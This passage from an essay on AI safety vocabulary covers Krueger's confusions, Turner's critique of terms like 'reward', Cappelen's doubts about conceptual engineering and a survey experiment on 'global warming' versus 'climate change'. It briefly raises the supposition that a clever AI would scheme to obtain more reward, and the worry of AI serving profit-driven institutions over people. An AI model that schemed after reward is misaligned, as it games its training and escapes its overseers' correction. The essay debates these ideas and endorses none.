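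The last confusion is partly about words and partly about politics. Krueger mentions a paper he cowrote on gradual disempowerment, which argues that AI systems might end up aligned with institutions, such as companies, that care about profit and not fundamentally about people. A separate name for existential safety reminds people that this danger could exist even after engineers solve alignment, though it doesn't indicate how large the danger is.

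Krueger observes that all five confusions make the situation seem better than it is. This would fit the suspicion that companies benefit from vague words, but Krueger chose which confusions to list. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, has complained about words that make AI seem more dangerous than anyone has shown it to be.

### Names that carry in assumptions

*Dreams of AI alignment* (Turner, 2024) warns that a suggestive name can lead people to accept a claim without evidence. It quotes a 1970s memo by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about programmers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott suggested that they call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 understood something.

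Turner's list of suspect terms includes "agents", "power-seeking" and "reward". In reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by trial and error, the reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the AI. The word suggests a treat that the AI wants, so a reader may find it obvious that a clever AI would scheme to get more of it. Turner thinks this gets cause and effect backwards, because the reward shapes the AI but the AI probably won't pursue the reward. Krueger's post also warns about words, but it compares training an AI to giving a dog treats.

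Turner also wrote that the argument for an accidental AI disaster rests largely on "subtle word games". A commenter replied with what amounts to Chalmers's test. He took a well-known argument for the risk, replaced "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement", and said it worked just as well. Turner disagreed because he thought it was harder, without the word, to justify singling out particular guesses about an AI's long-term goals. They still disagreed after barring the word, but they had a clearer question about which goals this kind of training produces. Turner added that he hadn't meant the essay to prove his remark about word games.

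Another commenter wanted people to criticize bad arguments instead of vocabulary. When he used the technical term "expectation", he meant a weighted average, and he didn't want to keep proving that he knew an AI might not be expecting anything. This is reasonable among experts who know each other's habits. Turner was more worried about newcomers, and estimated that he had lost about 3,000 hours because of such words.

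The names proposed for catastrophic-risk research can mislead in the same way. "Superalignment" sounds like a stronger version of something companies already do, although the problem might need entirely different methods. "Safe superintelligence" makes it easy to assume that superintelligence can be made safe. A label like G0034 would avoid these assumptions, but it wouldn't tell job applicants what the work is. McDermott saw a practical reason for modest names, joking that if researchers had called "mechanical translation" "word-by-word text manipulation", they might still be getting government money.

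### Cappelen's doubt about control

A name that passes Chalmers's test may still change its meaning later. Cappelen, in *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, doubts that anyone can do much about this. What a word refers to depends partly on its history, which nobody can change or fully know, and partly on how people use the word, which for an English word means billions of separate occasions. Even someone who knew all these facts wouldn't know how they combine to give the word its meaning. On this view, astronomers were partly lucky if their vote changed the meaning of "planet".

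Cappelen's argument is weaker for a newly coined name and gets stronger as the name becomes popular. "Prepotent AI" had almost no history when Critch and Krueger defined it, and most of its few users had learned it from them. The argument also matters less inside a single conversation, where two people can use "aligned₁" and "aligned₂" for an hour without anyone else's cooperation. Cappelen's doubt therefore counts more against renaming a field than against clarifying a particular argument.

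Cappelen also argues that people can really disagree even when they mean different things by a word. Two people who apply "family" to slightly different groups can still disagree about families, and their disagreement can affect how they live. He thinks a topic can stay the same while the meaning of the word changes. If so, the engineer and the extinction researcher may share a topic despite their different definitions, and giving their work separate names could hide what they have in common. Chalmers could answer that they will still find what they have in common if they bar the word, because they can describe whatever they both care about without it.

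### Experiments on renaming

Research on climate terms shows that changing a name can have a large effect on public opinion. In *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011) found that conservative American think tanks preferred "global warming" on their websites, while liberal ones preferred "climate change". They then asked 2,267 American adults whether the phenomenon was real, randomly assigning each person one of the two terms. People answered on a seven-point scale from definitely not happening to definitely happening.

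| Share who said it was real | "Global warming" | "Climate change" |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 44.0% | 60.2% |
| Democrats | 86.9% | 86.4% |
| Gap between the parties | 42.9 points | 26.2 points |

The new term reduced the gap by 16.7 points, almost entirely because Republicans answered differently. Mongabay's *Republicans believe in climate change but not global warming* (2011) quotes the researchers as suggesting that people can easily dismiss "global warming" during a cold spell because the term implies rising temperatures, whereas "climate change" is compatible with unusual weather of any kind.

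The experiment changed the wording of the question as well as the name. In one version, the world's temperature may have been "going up" over the past 100 years, and in the other it may have been "changing". A person can believe that the temperature has been changing without believing that it has been rising. Some of the extra agreement between the parties may therefore be verbal in Chalmers's sense, because people could say yes to a weaker claim in the new question. Other survey experiments on the same two terms have given seemingly inconsistent results.

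An experiment like this measures how the public reacts to a name. If voters took "AI existential safety" more seriously than "AI safety", that would be useful to a campaigner, but it wouldn't show that the term helps researchers understand each other. The Twitter polls on whether "alignment" meant aimability or goalcraft came a little closer to testing this, since respondents said what they thought the word meant, but the polls didn't test whether a different word would have produced more agreement.

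To test this directly, experimenters could randomly split a group of AI researchers in half and show everyone short descriptions of 20 research projects. One half would say which projects count as "alignment", and the other half would say which count as "AI existential safety". If the second half agreed with one another more often, the newer name would be clearer, at least for those projects. The experimenters would also need to ask everyone how much they expected each project to reduce the risk of extinction. If two researchers in the same half disagreed about whether a project counted but gave the same estimate, their dispute would be verbal.
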